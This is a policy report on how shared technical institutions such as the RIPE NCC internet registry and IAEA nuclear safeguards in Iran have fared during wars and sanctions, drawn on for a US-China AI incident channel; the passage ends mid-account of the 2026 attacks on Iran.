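# How adversaries keep shared technical institutions running during conflict, and what AI safety cooperation can learn

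## What shared technical institutions do and what it means for one to survive

A shared technical institution is a body or standing arrangement through which rival states carry out a technical task together. Examples include the registry that assigns internet addresses across Europe, the international inspections of nuclear plants, the International Space Station, and the telephone link between the American and Chinese militaries. Rivals keep such arrangements despite their distrust because some tasks go badly when each state does them alone. Some institutions have kept working during wars between their members, while others have cut back to a few activities or stopped.

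In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling artificial intelligence (AI) incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Suppose a crisis breaks out over Taiwan, the self-governed island that China claims as its territory, and in the same week an AI system in one country begins to damage computer networks in the other. Would officials still send messages through the channel, and would anyone reply? The channel has no history from which to judge, so the record of older shared institutions is now of practical use.

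### Five kinds of shared task

These bodies do different work, and they break in different places.

A registry keeps a single list that everybody relies on. The internet's numbering registries, for example, record which network holds which block of addresses. The list is useful only if there are no competing versions, because if two registries gave the same block to different networks, traffic meant for one could end up at the other. The work is clerical and continues every day. A state that wanted to hurt a rival through a registry would have to get the rival's entries removed or frozen.

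An inspectorate sends people and instruments to check what a state has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material, through accounting, inspection and surveillance measures known as safeguards. An inspectorate's weak point is access, because the government whose declarations it is checking controls the visas, the roads and entry to the sites.

Scientific and regulatory commissions bring members together to pool research and agree on rules. The Antarctic Treaty meetings and the Arctic Council both do this, and both decide by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Their work is seasonal, so a missed meeting does little harm at first, which makes a pause tempting but also easier to repair.

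Partners that operate a machine together cannot pause in this way. The International Space Station needs ground controllers and crew from both the American and Russian sides day and night, and a partner that walked out would put the station in danger.

Warning lines, by contrast, stand idle for nearly all of their existence and matter for a few hours. The AI incident channel is of this kind. Joint evaluation, in which two parties test AI models for dangerous abilities with shared methods, tests or staff, would be closer to an inspectorate. If the parties only agreed on methods, it would be closer to a scientific commission.

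### Three levels of survival

An institution that still exists after a war may be doing very little. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), a study of international economic organisations since 1950, found that about 52 percent of its sample were alive and functioning, nearly 38 percent were "zombies" that endured without doing much, and around 10 percent were essentially dead. Counting every organisation that still existed as a survivor would have put nine in ten in that group. In *Life, Death, Inertia, Change* (2020), Gray argued that researchers miss much of what happens inside organisations when they record only whether each one exists.

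Survival is therefore better judged at three levels. A body survives in law when its treaty, statute or agreement remains in force and the rivals remain parties to it. It survives in routine work when it keeps doing what it did before the crisis and the rivals still take part. It survives in crisis use when the parties use it during the crisis for its intended purpose. Work that continues among allies after a rival leaves or the allies exclude it does not count as survival of the shared institution.

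Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, proposes using an organisation's own past meetings and outputs as the baseline for its routine work, because normal rates of activity differ too much between organisations for a common standard. If meetings and outputs both hold steady or grow, the organisation is alive. If members keep meeting while outputs fall, it is probably stagnating. New kinds of output suggest that it is changing, and a lasting fall in both measures means decline. As Gray points out, these measures don't show whether the organisation does its job well. For example, an inspectorate could make as many visits as before without ever inspecting the most important building.

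An institution's survival in law has some value by itself. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States created in 1948 to help run the Marshall Plan, lost its main purpose when the aid ran out in the 1950s. Its members kept meeting but produced little. In 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, with new tasks, and Gray credits the regular meetings with preserving a forum in which they could negotiate the change. But the members were allies, and nobody was trying to use the organisation against anybody else. The Arctic Council is a better test of whether a dormant body keeps its value between enemies.

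The telephone link between the American and Chinese militaries shows that a shared institution can exist in law and pass routine tests yet be of no use in a crisis. The two governments agreed on the link in 2008. David Sedney, who negotiated it for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff picked up for test calls and holiday greetings but put off anything sensitive until their leaders were ready to talk, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). In February 2023, within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call and the Chinese defence minister declined.

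An arrangement with little legal basis can also carry messages that a well-drafted one does not. In the 1950s the American and Chinese governments did not recognise each other and had almost no formal basis for relations, yet they began regular talks and quietly kept them going until Henry Kissinger's visit to China in 1971. The meetings may have been little more than structured shouting matches, as *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes them, but observers credit them with lowering the risk of war at several points.

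What counts as crisis use, and how quickly it must happen, depends on the kind of institution. A registry passes if it keeps recording changes for networks on both sides of a front line, which is its ordinary work under worse conditions. An inspectorate passes if its inspectors get in while the fighting or the threat of it lasts. They can miss a week, but after some months without access they lose what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where nuclear material is and how much there is, and they cannot easily rebuild it. A commission can skip a season. A warning line must work within hours, but the 2008 agreement gives the receiving side 48 hours or more to respond to a request for a call.

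The test also requires that the parties have agreed on what the body is for. When they announced the AI channel, they had not publicly settled its purpose. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

### Linkage, mutual dependence and host-state law

Gray separates two reasons why an organisation may produce little. Its staff may lack the means, or its member states may be unwilling to authorise anything. In the second case, she warns, redesign "cannot substitute for political authorization". This also limits what good design can do for a crisis channel. When the 2023 call failed, Chinese officials said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation, and better equipment would not have changed their minds.

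An institution's design may still matter, because it can change what a government loses by withholding authorisation and whether that government makes the decision at all. Three ideas help explain how.

Linkage here means suspending cooperation in one field, or threatening to, to gain leverage or show anger in another. In a U.S. State Department volume on the first Nixon administration, the word means tying progress on one issue with the Soviet Union to progress on others, which left room for reward as well as punishment. China used the punitive form in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), the ministry cancelled talks between military commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings under an agreement on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on returning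 illegal immigrants and on legal assistance in criminal cases.

Cooperation on migrants and criminal evidence had nothing to do with the visit. Linkage works this way: a government takes away something the other side wants, even if it is unrelated to the dispute. The loss of the maritime safety meetings is more worrying. They exist to help the two navies avoid accidents, and China cancelled them in a week when accidents around Taiwan had become more likely. Even when both sides benefit from a safety body, a government can target it because the other side finds it useful.

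How often governments end technical cooperation probably depends on how much they would lose by ending it. Two sides are mutually dependent when neither can run the shared system alone, or leave it, without serious loss. On the International Space Station, the Russian segment has long supplied much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, while American solar arrays supply much of the Russian segment's electricity. Either government could end the cooperation, but it would damage its own space programme. If only one side needs the system, the other has little to lose by withdrawing and can use that threat to pressure it.

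Host-state law is the law of the country where a body has its seat, including sanctions that the body must obey whatever its own rules say. The RIPE NCC, the registry that assigns internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, is an association under Dutch law, based in Amsterdam. When the European Union puts a Russian company on its sanctions list, the registry has to comply, even though it aims to treat all networks alike. Unlike linkage, this can happen without anyone singling out the registry. Organisations that states create by treaty usually have more protection. The IAEA, for example, sits in Vienna under an agreement with Austria that grants it legal immunities, which a private association lacks.

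A warning line between two capitals has no headquarters, so host-state law barely affects it. It also creates very little mutual dependence, since a government that ignores a call loses only the information it would have received that day. As a warning line, the AI incident channel therefore starts out, in theory, most exposed to linkage.

### The choice of cases

Seven cases supply most of the evidence, and they run from rivals at peace to states at war with each other.

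| Case | Kind of body | Relations between the rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Internet numbering after Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Registry | Russia and Ukraine at war |
| Nuclear safeguards in Iran | Inspectorate | Iran under attack by Israel and the United States in 2025 and 2026 |
| Monitors at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant | Inspectorate | Russia and Ukraine at war, with Russian forces holding the plant |
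| The Antarctic Treaty | Commission | Argentina and Britain at war in 1982, at peace since |
| The Arctic Council | Commission | Russia and seven Western states at peace, in deep dispute since 2022 |
| The International Space Station and other space links | Jointly operated machine | The United States and Russia at peace, in deep dispute since 2022 |
| Military hotlines and nuclear exchanges | Warning lines | The United States, Russia and China at peace, with repeated crises |

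Several of these failed, wholly or in part. Inspectors lost access to Iran's bombed enrichment sites, seven of the Arctic Council's eight members stopped attending its meetings in March 2022, and the Chinese military has left calls unanswered. The official American and Chinese talks on AI come afterwards, and any lessons would have to apply to them.

This report includes failed institutions to guard against selection bias, the error that arises when the way of choosing cases favours one answer. Someone who studied only institutions that lasted could easily mistake any feature they shared for a cause of survival. Looking for the same features in institutions that collapsed helps test whether they explain survival.

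Technical work does not guarantee that an institution will survive a war. The Universal Postal Union and the International Telecommunication Union both survived the First World War, but a secretariat that governments had founded in 1902 to standardise the names of medicines stopped work. It had nine member states when war broke out, but travel became difficult and money ran short. Of 561 intergovernmental organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 had ceased to exist by 2015. Technical and scientific organisations have lasted better than security ones, which is somewhat encouraging for a registry but less so for a crisis line, because a crisis line is a technical arrangement with a security purpose.

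Seven cases are too few to settle much by themselves. They differ in several ways at once, including the number of members, the age of the institution, and whether there was fighting, so comparing them can make an explanation more or less plausible but cannot isolate a single cause. The evidence on warning lines may also be skewed toward failures, because governments conduct crisis communication in secret. A refused call can reach the newspapers within days, as it did in 2023, while a call that calmed a dangerous situation may never become public. Most of what outsiders know about the line between the United States and China comes from American officials, who were usually the ones calling.

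## Internet numbering and routing after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Unlike military hotline calls, which governments keep private, most of an internet registry's work is public, so outsiders can check in some detail how one has worked through a war. Network operators in Russia and Ukraine get their internet addresses from the same registry, the RIPE NCC in Amsterdam. Within days of Russia's invasion on 24 February 2022, the Ukrainian government asked the bodies that run the internet's shared lists to remove Russia from them.

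### Who keeps the list and who carries the traffic

A device needs a numerical address to communicate over the internet. IPv4, the older kind of address, allows for only about 4.3 billion, and the registries have nearly run out, so operators buy and sell blocks of them. IPv6 addresses are newer and plentiful, but many networks still depend on IPv4. People rarely see these addresses because the domain name system translates names into numbers.

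The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, coordinates the internet's names and numbers globally. It maintains the root zone, a small file showing who runs each top-level domain, such as .org or Russia's .ru. It also hands large blocks of numbers to five regional registries, which assign smaller blocks to operators. One of these registries, the RIPE NCC, takes its rules from open discussion among network operators and others in its region. Its members, mostly internet providers, elect its board.

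More than 70,000 separate networks carry the internet's traffic, according to *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* (Aben, 2022), a study by the RIPE NCC's research coordinator. ICANN and the registries carry none of it. Each network, called an autonomous system, has an identifying number that also comes from a registry. It announces to its neighbours which address blocks it can reach. The neighbours add their own numbers and pass the announcement on, so every network ends up with a list of possible paths to each block. Routers use short paths by default, but an operator can choose a longer one or refuse to deal with a particular neighbour. Smaller networks usually pay a larger one to carry their traffic to the rest of the internet, a service called transit. Many also swap traffic directly at internet exchanges, shared facilities where hundreds of networks connect.

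A registry entry is therefore somewhat like an entry in a land register. If the RIPE NCC deleted a Russian provider's entry, the provider's routers could keep announcing the same addresses and its neighbours could keep accepting them. Problems would arise if the registry later assigned those addresses to someone else and both networks announced them.

A newer service, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), gives the registries more power than this. Networks originally took each other's announcements on trust, so one network could claim another's addresses, by accident or to intercept traffic. On 28 March 2022, for example, the Russian network TComm leaked an announcement for Twitter's addresses, according to the Internet Society's *Two Months of War* (2022). To guard against this, the registry gives each address holder a certificate, which the holder uses to sign a statement naming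 the network that may announce its addresses. Routers that check these statements discard any announcement that contradicts one, but most of them still accept an announcement if there is no statement.

A registry could do little harm by deleting a signed statement, but it could issue a new one that contradicted the holder's announcements, for instance by authorising no network at all. Every router that checks these statements would then stop using the route. In *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions*, Groothuis, Woodcock, Osman and colleagues (2022), a group of internet engineers, officials and politicians, considered this as a way of punishing the Russian military. They judged that it would be precise, quick, reversible and reasonably effective, but rejected it as an unacceptable risk because networks might leave the security system once it was used for sanctions, making the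 whole internet less secure.

### Ukraine's requests and the two refusals

In a letter to ICANN on 28 February, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's deputy prime minister and minister for digital transformation, asked it to revoke the domains .ru, .рф (the Cyrillic equivalent) and .su (left over from the Soviet Union). He also asked for help revoking the security certificates of websites under those domains, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Third, he asked for the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg, which hold copies of the root zone, to be shut down. He argued that Russian propaganda depended on websites, and that without them people would look for reliable information elsewhere. In a second letter, to the RIPE NCC, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine repeated the three demands and also asked the registry to withdraw the right of all its Russian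 members to use their addresses.

ICANN refused Fedorov's requests on 2 March. Some of what he wanted was outside its control, since other companies issue the certificates and independent operators run the root servers. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, said that ICANN's policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. He wrote that the system could not work if one country's request could decide what happened inside another, and that such a change would permanently damage trust in it. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off* quotes his letter, in which he wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority".

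The RIPE NCC's managing director, Hans Petter Holen, answered by letter on 10 March. RIPE NCC (2022) condemned the violence against Ukraine and dealt with the first three demands in an appendix, as matters for other bodies or contrary to a strong consensus that the domain name system must stay neutral. Holen treated only the fourth as concerning the registry's main work. He said that the registry had no mandate to withdraw the addresses, that community policy and Dutch law governed it, and that it could not act alone. He also said that withdrawal would probably have little immediate effect on traffic in Russia but could harm the coordination on which stable operations depend. Operators also use the registry to find out where traffic comes from, so removing the Russian entries would have made it harder to block Russian networks.

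A registry has an obvious interest in opposing interference with its work, but Groothuis and colleagues, who wanted sanctions of some kind, came to much the same view of Ukraine's demands. They wrote that removing .ru would have cut off mostly civilians, while the Russian military probably relied on name servers it controlled. Russia would also have set up a rival root, and other countries might have followed. Switching off the root servers in Russia would have achieved nothing, since almost any name server can hold a copy of the root zone. They noted that the RIPE NCC's members could adopt a policy of withdrawing addresses, which qualifies Holen's point about the mandate, but that the previous holders could keep using them.

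Ukraine was asking for measures that would have damaged the shared system while doing little to the Russian state. Mutual dependence ought to protect a shared system from such measures, and here the protection came largely from the division of labour between the registry and the networks that carry traffic. Because the registry carries no traffic itself, controlling it would not have given either side much of a weapon, at least without tampering with the signed routing records.

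The RIPE NCC kept serving both countries. Holen promised that Ukrainian members would not lose their addresses if they could not pay their bills or complete their paperwork. The registry gave Russian members a similar assurance when sanctions on banks stopped their payments, as RIPE Labs' *EU Sanctions and Our Russian Membership* explains. Some readers were furious, including one who commented that the registry had threatened to take away his own organisation's addresses when it had trouble paying. He called the treatment of Russian members "a very strange 'neutrality'".

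### Networks that cut the links themselves

Companies that carried traffic could do what the registry would not, and several did. Cogent, an American firm and one of the world's largest carriers, told its Russian customers on 3 March that it would end their service the next day, citing the invasion, economic sanctions and the uncertain security situation. It also took back the addresses it had lent them. Madory (2022), in *Updated*, an analysis for the network monitoring firm Kentik, found that the Russian carriers VEON and Transtelecom lost the connection minutes after the deadline, but that the state telecoms company Rostelecom and the mobile operator MegaFon were still using Cogent three days later.

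Lumen, then the leading foreign supplier of transit to Russia, at first said only that it would stop selling new services there. It then announced that it was leaving the country because of "the heightened risk of state action", in a statement that MediaWell reproduces. On 11 March the London Internet Exchange (LINX) suspended Rostelecom and MegaFon. Its board had taken legal advice on sanctions against named individuals and the companies they control, according to Data Center Dynamics' *London Internet Exchange disconnects Megafon and Rostelecom*. The companies made these decisions themselves, prompted by sanctions law and security worries as well as anger at the war.

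All this changed surprisingly little. Aben compared the large carriers' connections to Russian-registered networks on 1 February and 19 March 2022. Cogent had lost eight and gained none, Lumen had lost seven and gained two, and the Swedish carrier Arelion had lost thirteen and gained six. To see what the London suspension did, he used test messages that had always passed through MegaFon's connection there. On the afternoon of 11 March, most began to travel through other connections in London or through exchanges in Amsterdam and Frankfurt. About a quarter still went through MegaFon's network, other carriers handled the rest, and the destinations remained reachable. The one worrying sign was a daily rise and fall in delays on Rostelecom and Transtelecom, a typical symptom of congestion.

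*The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (Trusin, Bertholdo and Santanna, 2022) examined the routing tables of five exchanges, in Amsterdam, London, Seattle, São Paulo and Australia, from just before the invasion until 29 April. By the end, an average of 11.12 percent of the Ukrainian networks had disappeared from each exchange's tables. The figure for Russia was 10.94 percent, but enough new Russian networks had appeared to leave the total higher than before the war, so the Russian losses may reflect little more than ordinary reorganisation. The Ukrainian losses coincided with a series of outages, including a blackout after the bombing of a power plant in the Sumy region and a cyberattack on the provider Ukrtelecom.

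The study covers only two months and only the routes that networks share openly at these exchanges. Transit contracts often run for a year, so some disconnections may have come later. Still, by spring 2022, Russian bombing and hacking had disrupted Ukraine's connections more than Western companies had disrupted Russia's. Russia had many suppliers, so when one left, traffic moved to another.

The cuts also affected people with no part in the war. Madory noted that Cogent's withdrawal had knock-on effects in Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, because VEON and Transtelecom carry traffic for Central Asia. Aben saw the same daily pattern of congestion begin at Kazakhstan's main provider.

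### Where Dutch law overrides neutrality

In 2014 the RIPE NCC's board resolved that political disputes should not affect the means of communication, including correctly registered internet numbers. It promised to take "all lawful steps available" to serve all its members. That promise is limited by the law of its host state, which obliges the registry to apply European Union sanctions. According to *RIPE NCC and Sanctions* (Fragkouli, 2022), a presentation by the registry's chief legal officer, breaking them is a crime punishable by up to six years in prison for individuals.

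EU financial sanctions require organisations to freeze the "economic resources" of listed people and companies. The RIPE NCC, a regional internet registry, had long believed that internet addresses were not economic resources. In 2020, after Dutch prosecutors began pressing for stricter enforcement, it asked the Ministry of Foreign Affairs for a ruling and an exemption. At the end of the year, the ministry replied that registrations were economic resources and that it had no legal basis for exempting them (Fragkouli, 2023, *RIPE NCC Roundtable Europe 2023 Sanctions*). It did accept a compromise under which the registry had to stop sanctioned holders from transferring their addresses or getting new ones, but did not have to delete their entries.

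A freeze like this applies to the registration, and the holder can still use the addresses. An Iranian provider under sanctions, for example, can still connect its customers, but it cannot buy or sell address blocks or receive new ones. This may badly hurt a growing company but have little effect on one whose size is stable.

At first the freezes affected only three members, under the sanctions on Iran and Syria. Some people saw even this as a breach of principle, because ICANN's criteria for recognising a regional registry require it to treat all the organisations it serves equally. In 2021 Kurt, a participant on a RIPE NCC mailing list, pointed out that providers in Iran and Syria no longer received equal service and asked what the consequences would be. So far the registry has kept its recognition, and the freezes remain in place.

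After the invasion, the EU added many Russian companies and individuals to its sanctions lists. Its sixth package of sanctions on Russia, adopted in 2022, exempted resources "strictly necessary" for electronic communications. The RIPE NCC asked the Dutch authorities whether this covered internet numbers, and in spring 2023 they confirmed that it did (Fragkouli, 2023, *Dutch Authorities Confirm Internet Number Resources Fall Within Sanctions Exemption*). In June the registry began to restore normal service to 49 holders of these numbers. A few sanctioned Russian holders fell outside the exemption and remained under restrictions (Fragkouli, *A Note on Our Latest Sanctions Transparency Report*).

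From September 2022 the European Commission repeatedly asked the Dutch government whether the sanctions required the blocking of internet providers in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, a question Ukraine had first raised soon after the invasion. Dutch officials answered for months that they had no update, according to an investigation by the newspaper Trouw and the journalists' platform Investico that Curaçao Chronicle's *Netherlands ignored EU sanctions to block Russian internet traffic* (2024) summarises. They eventually decided that the RIPE NCC could continue to serve providers in Russia and the occupied areas, and the foreign ministry conceded that the decision had taken longer than was desirable. A foreign ministry that supported Ukraine had therefore decided how far the registry could be neutral in the war, and it could have decided otherwise.

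Sanctions checks affected many more holders than the sanctions themselves did. When the RIPE NCC's software finds a possible match between a holder and a sanctions list, the registry must treat the holder as sanctioned until its staff investigate. The July quarterly report (RIPE NCC, 2026) gives the following counts.

| Date | Alerts so far | Awaiting or under investigation | On hold | Confirmed and applicable |
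|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2022 | 766 | 535 | 0 | 4 |
| 31 March 2023 | 1,046 | 592 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 July 2023 | 1,205 | 601 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 July 2026 | 2,172 | 110 | 16 | 25 |

"On hold" covers holders that did not cooperate with the checks or could not produce the documents. By July 2026, the registry had cleared 2,021 of the 2,172 alerts. But in mid-2023, about 600 holders, not all of them Russian, could not register changes while they waited for an answer. If a wartime registry should be judged by whether it keeps recording changes for both sides, it was failing these holders, although their networks kept running.

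Holders that were frozen or on hold had a total of 4.8 million IPv4 addresses in July 2026. Two Iranian members, on hold since August 2025, had about 4.4 million of these, while Russian holders had just 1,024. By this measure, four years into the war, the restrictions mostly affected Iran, which was not fighting in it.

Between 3 and 8 September 2026, the RIPE NCC froze the registrations of 28 more Russian holders, covering 14,592 IPv4 addresses, according to Domain Brief's *Das RIPE NCC friert erstmals Adressen vieler russischer Inhaber ein*, which reports on the registry's October figures. Alerts had reached 2,339 and confirmed cases 53, more than twice as many as in July. The registry did not explain why it had frozen so many registrations at once. The addresses are still routed, as after the earlier freezes.

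American sanctions do not bind the RIPE NCC, but it also screens its members against them because Dutch banks consider them and might refuse payments. Even a registry completely exempt from EU law would depend on banks to process its payments.

### Does neutrality protect abusers?

Ukrainians have a more serious complaint than the 2022 refusal. They say armed men in occupied areas have forced providers to sign over their IP addresses, and a registry that records every properly documented transfer may therefore record stolen addresses. *Weaponization of stolen IP addresses*, from the Ukrainian state news agency Ukrinform, quotes a member of parliament, Oleksandr Fedienko, who says that torture and coercion accompanied the thefts. He also accuses Russia of taking control of the RIPE NCC by placing its people on the board, a charge that fits poorly with the registry's public condemnation of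 the invasion.

The RIPE NCC changed its procedures in response to the danger of coerced transfers. Felipe Victolla Silveira, then its chief operations officer, described a voluntary lock that lets holders block transfers of their own addresses for a time, and said the idea came from concerns Ukrainians had raised at a RIPE meeting. One critic replied that a legally binding order could override the lock, and that the occupiers could issue such an order themselves because the registry accepted documents from the occupation authorities. Sander, a participant in the mailing-list debate, left that point for the registry's lawyers to answer. The question is difficult because rejecting the documents would mean taking a position on who governs the territory, and accepting them arguably does too.

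Stark Industries Solutions, a web hosting company, appeared in Britain two weeks before the invasion, and its servers became a major source of Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned the company and the two Moldovan brothers who ran it. Later that year, the security firm Recorded Future reported that Stark had started moving its IP addresses and other assets to related companies before the sanctions took effect, and that the business continued under new names. The RIPE NCC's July 2026 list of frozen and on-hold holders contains no company registered in Britain or Moldova.

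The registry can freeze only what a sanctioned holder still has on the day it is listed. To stop Stark earlier, the registry would have had to decide before any government did that a paying customer was an abuser. A freeze would not have disconnected the servers, but the networks that sold Stark its connections could have done so at any time. Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected* describes a similar outcome for Aeza, another sanctioned hosting company, whose suppliers kept it online. Neutrality was convenient for the abusers in these cases, but the decisive help came from the companies paid to carry their traffic.

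Groothuis and colleagues proposed a way to impose sanctions without involving the registries. Their statement appeared on the same day as the RIPE NCC's refusal, and its signatories included members of the European Parliament, ICANN's founding president and a member of the RIPE NCC's own board. The signatories opposed cutting off whole populations but considered military and propaganda agencies legitimate targets. A small new body would decide by open discussion and consensus which networks and domains to list, and publish the list as a data feed. Network operators could subscribe to the feed and block the entries automatically, as many already do with lists of spammers. Bill Woodcock, the head of the internet infrastructure organisation Packet Clearing House, announced the plan on a mailing list for North American network operators (Woodcock, 2022, *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*).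 He expected the feed to be empty 99 percent of the time.

Not all the operators were convinced, and one asked whom they would "censor and ostracize next". Woodcock replied that it would be a different name each time, never more than one and not often, and that limiting the list to military and propaganda networks would prevent abuse. Beckman (2022), in *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*, objected that the statement was full of vague terms such as "international norms" and far too open to interpretation. Beckman's objection seems stronger. Operators rarely argue over who belongs on a spam list because few people defend spammers, but a body deciding which army's networks deserved blocking would be arguing over the war itself. It is hard to imagine engineers from all the countries involved reaching consensus on that.

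Woodcock and others then set up the more modest Internet Sanctions Project, which aims to give operators machine-readable lists of the people and organisations that governments have already sanctioned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Governments still decide whom to punish, and the lists help providers obey the law without having to work out which addresses belong to each sanctioned name.

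Some governments now also act on the networks directly. On 27 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce filed an order against RETN, an international carrier that provides transit in Russia. The order bars RETN from carrying or exchanging traffic in the United States or for Americans from 1 January 2027, according to *What the RETN Order Exposes* by van Mook, a former RIPE NCC board member. RETN was one of the carriers that picked up MegaFon's traffic after the London Internet Exchange suspended MegaFon in 2022.

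## Nuclear safeguards in Iran before and after the attacks of 2025 and 2026

The RIPE NCC can serve networks on both sides of a war from an office in Amsterdam, but the IAEA's inspectors have to enter the buildings they check. They lost access to Iran's most important nuclear sites in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed them, and have not regained it.

### How safeguards work

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. Each state signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA to put this into practice. Iran's took effect in 1974.

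A state first declares its nuclear facilities to the IAEA, sends design information for each, and reports how much nuclear material each one holds and in what form. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location where it uses nuclear material. Inspectors then compare the buildings with the designs, partly to rule out hidden pipes that could carry material away.

From then on, operators record every movement of uranium, and the state sends the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors check these figures by counting containers, weighing some of them and taking samples to measure the enrichment. They normally do a full stocktake once a year.

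Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras and on seals, which are fastenings that nobody can open and close again without leaving a trace. If an inspector measures a cylinder of uranium, seals it, and returns three months later to find the seal intact and nothing suspicious on the camera, the old measurement still holds and the IAEA has kept its continuity of knowledge. If that continuity is lost, inspectors must measure everything again, and they may find less uranium than the records show. At a bombed plant, they would then have to work out whether the explosion scattered or buried the missing uranium or whether the state moved it.

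How often inspectors need to check nuclear material depends on how quickly the state could use it in a weapon. The IAEA uses a measure called the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent of the isotope uranium-235 (U-235), it is 25 kg of U-235. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of that much within a month.

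The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the attacks began. Inspectors had measured 432.9 kg of this, and the IAEA calculated the rest from Iran's information and past operating records. At 60 percent enrichment, the stock contained about 264 kg of U-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each, which is the basis for the common statement that Iran had enough for ten weapons. Iran would probably enrich the material further, to about 90 percent, before using it. One significant quantity is about 42 kg of the 60 percent uranium, so inspectors would have to account for more than nine-tenths of the stock to be sure that Iran had not kept back enough for one bomb.

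The IAEA cannot force a government to give inspectors access. When inspectors cannot do their work, the agency's director general, currently Rafael Grossi, reports this to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

### What the IAEA had already lost

Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted extra monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and to places beyond the declared facilities. It also ended its practice of telling the IAEA about new facilities as soon as it decided to build them. Inspectors lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges,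 the machines that enrich uranium. Since then the IAEA has been unable to say how many centrifuges Iran has.

Inspectors could still measure the uranium itself. They were at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, on 14 May 2025. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The Board delayed reporting this to the Security Council to give Iran more time, as Western governments later explained in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

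The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to an immediate inspection. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel attacked that day and they cancelled. They have never seen the plant, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is.

### From the June 2025 strikes to the Cairo agreement

The strikes lasted until 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections on the first day of the strikes, with Iran's agreement, and had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month, according to its September report to the Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran did not suspend cooperation until after they had left, although some later accounts, including Rahman's *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* (2026), say it asked them to leave. On 2 July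 its president signed a law halting cooperation until the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body, decided that certain conditions had been met.

In August Iran proposed a new arrangement under which the IAEA would request each visit to an undamaged site separately. Iran would report on the damaged sites within a month of finalising the deal, and the two sides would negotiate access to those sites only after that. Grossi replied that the existing safeguards agreement remained in force and that Iran could not suspend it. Both sides kept talking, and inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station on 27 and 28 August.

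On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed a compromise in Cairo. The IAEA's November report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), sets out the terms. The IAEA would give advance notice of visits to undamaged sites, as before, and Iran would report on the damaged sites and the uranium in them "at the earliest possible time". Technical staff would review how to inspect each facility. Grossi told the Board that Iran would follow its new internal procedures and that these would open the way to inspections, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*.

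The agreement let the IAEA say that its rights were unchanged and let Iran keep its security council in charge of every visit. It set no date for Iran's report on the bombed sites, so Iran could delay the report without clearly breaking the agreement, and Iran never sent it.

On 28 September, UN sanctions on Iran came back into force under a mechanism in the 2015 deal. Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's security council, said on 20 October that Iran had cancelled the Cairo agreement for that reason, JNS reported. On 20 November, the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution demanding full compliance, according to Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran formally told the IAEA the same day that the agreement was over. This was linkage, since Iran ended the agreement in response to sanctions and a diplomatic vote.

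Iran still allowed some visits. In mid-February 2026, three months after ending the agreement, it let inspectors into a waste store at Karaj and a location in Tehran that they had been asking to see.

### Another war, and a report to the Security Council

By then Iran had set a broader condition. In a letter of 2 February, quoted in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while threats continued, and said that ending the threats would allow more cooperation. Grossi answered the next day that Iran could not make its legal duty depend on an end to the threats. He attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and the two sides planned technical discussions in Vienna for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel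 attacked again.

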